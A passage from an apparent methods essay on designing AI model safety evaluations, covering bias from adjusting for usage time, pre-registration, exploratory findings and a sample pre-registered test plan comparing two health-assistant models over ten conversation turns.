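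The updated abstract gives no reason for the change. Whether or not that prompted the change, the earlier analysis may have been biased, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned condition itself affected. People used the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes a day on average and text for 4.35. Among people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than average. If keen users are more prone to dependence, this makes voice look safer than it is.

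A rough calculation suggests that adjusting for daily use could reverse the direction of the result. In the earlier version, dependence rose by 0.10 for each unit of daily use. If that unit is a minute, as in the paper's plots, the extra use of the engaging voice would add about 0.18 points to dependence. Without the adjustment, the difference would then be about −0.11 + 0.18 = +0.07.

An unadjusted comparison estimates the effect of giving people one chatbot instead of another, including any effect on how long they talk. Adjusting for how long they talk is an attempt to separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of longer use, which random assignment to a chatbot cannot do by itself. Evaluators comparing two models should make the unadjusted result the main one and say so before they collect the data.

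### Harms that nobody planned for

Fixed plans can miss unforeseen harms. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that harms from repeated use may develop without any single answer looking dangerous, and that an average can hide harm to a group of people. For example, an evaluation that counts only unsafe medical answers would miss users' growing reluctance to see a doctor. Evaluators cannot write a test for every such possibility in advance, so they need to read transcripts and look for unexpected patterns.

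Pre-registration lets evaluators explore the data freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory and don't give them the same standing as the planned test. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that searching through subgroups can produce unreliable findings. The usual remedy is to test any pattern found this way on new data. This takes years in a drug trial, but an evaluator who notices a jump in risk at turn 6 can often run another thousand conversations within days. If new conversations are expensive, evaluators can leave half of the original ones unread and use them for confirmation.

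It is sometimes right to act before a finding is confirmed. If an exploratory analysis suggests a severe harm, a provider can restrict the model while evaluators check the result. A temporary precaution requires weaker evidence than a claim that one model is more dangerous than another.

Labels such as "post hoc" also have to appear wherever the results are reported. Bresalier and colleagues labelled the 18-month finding as post hoc in the body of their paper, but that did little to help people who read only the abstract.

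### A sample plan

The plan below is for the ten-turn example. Suppose the two models are versions of a health assistant, and 80% of users continue after each turn. A panel that includes doctors and patients has chosen the margin.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and horizon | Turns, with every conversation running to turn 10 | People with serious problems may need long conversations. About 11% of real conversations go past turn 10, and the result will not cover those later turns. |
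| Event | First answer that helps a user treat a serious illness without a doctor | One such answer can be enough to cause harm. |
| Primary measure | Share of conversations with an event by turn 10 | A delay of a few turns does not help the user. |
| Margin | 2 percentage points, at both turn 5 and turn 10 | The panel would accept at most 20 extra failures per 1,000 conversations in return for the new model's other benefits. |
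| Sample | 8,000 different prompts, each sent once to each model during the same week | If the models are equally safe, the new one has about a 90% chance of passing. |
| Test | 95% interval for the difference in failure rates, paired by prompt. The new model passes if the upper end is below the margin at both turns. | The test does not assume proportional hazards. |
| Weights | Every failure counts equally | The same advice is as dangerous on turn 9 as on turn 2. A result weighted by actual use is secondary. |
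| Looks | None until all conversations are complete | No users are at risk during the test, and early turns could mislead. |
| Missing data | Rerun a crashed conversation once. If it crashes again before any event, count it as unsafe for the new model and safe for the baseline. | Missing data cannot make the new model look better. |
| Early endings | If a model ends a conversation itself, count no further events and report how often this happens | The user receives no more advice in that conversation. |
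| Judge | One fixed version for both models, with human labels on 400 conversations from each | The judge may make different errors on different models. |
| Change over time | Odds ratios for turns 1–5 and 6–10, and one test of whether they differ | Fixed periods leave no time scale to choose later. |
| If the curves cross | Report the turn at which they cross and the failure rates at turns 5 and 10. Call neither model safer at every length. The primary test still decides whether the new model passes. | The summary cannot then hide either period. |
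| Other findings | Label as exploratory and test on new prompts | Unexpected harms still need attention. |

Under the strict rule for missing data, leaving 1% of each model's conversations incomplete would add about one percentage point to the new model's apparent excess of failures, which is half the margin. Evaluators should therefore get the software working in a pilot before the evaluation starts.

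If the results matched the hazards in the example, the new model would pass at turn 5 but fail at turn 10, so it would fail the evaluation. With 8,000 conversations per model, the 95% intervals would put its failure rate 6.4 to 7.9 points below the baseline's at turn 5 and 5.0 to 7.5 points above it at turn 10, even without any precision gained from pairing. The report would state that the new model had fewer failures up to turn 7 and more from turn 8.

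The secondary result, weighted by actual use, favours the new model, which fails less often than the baseline because most users leave before the dangerous turns. The developer could reasonably argue for using this as the primary measure, but needed to present that argument to the panel before the test. The planned result at turn 5 could still support releasing the new model with a five-turn limit, provided that users cannot get around it by continuing in a new conversation.
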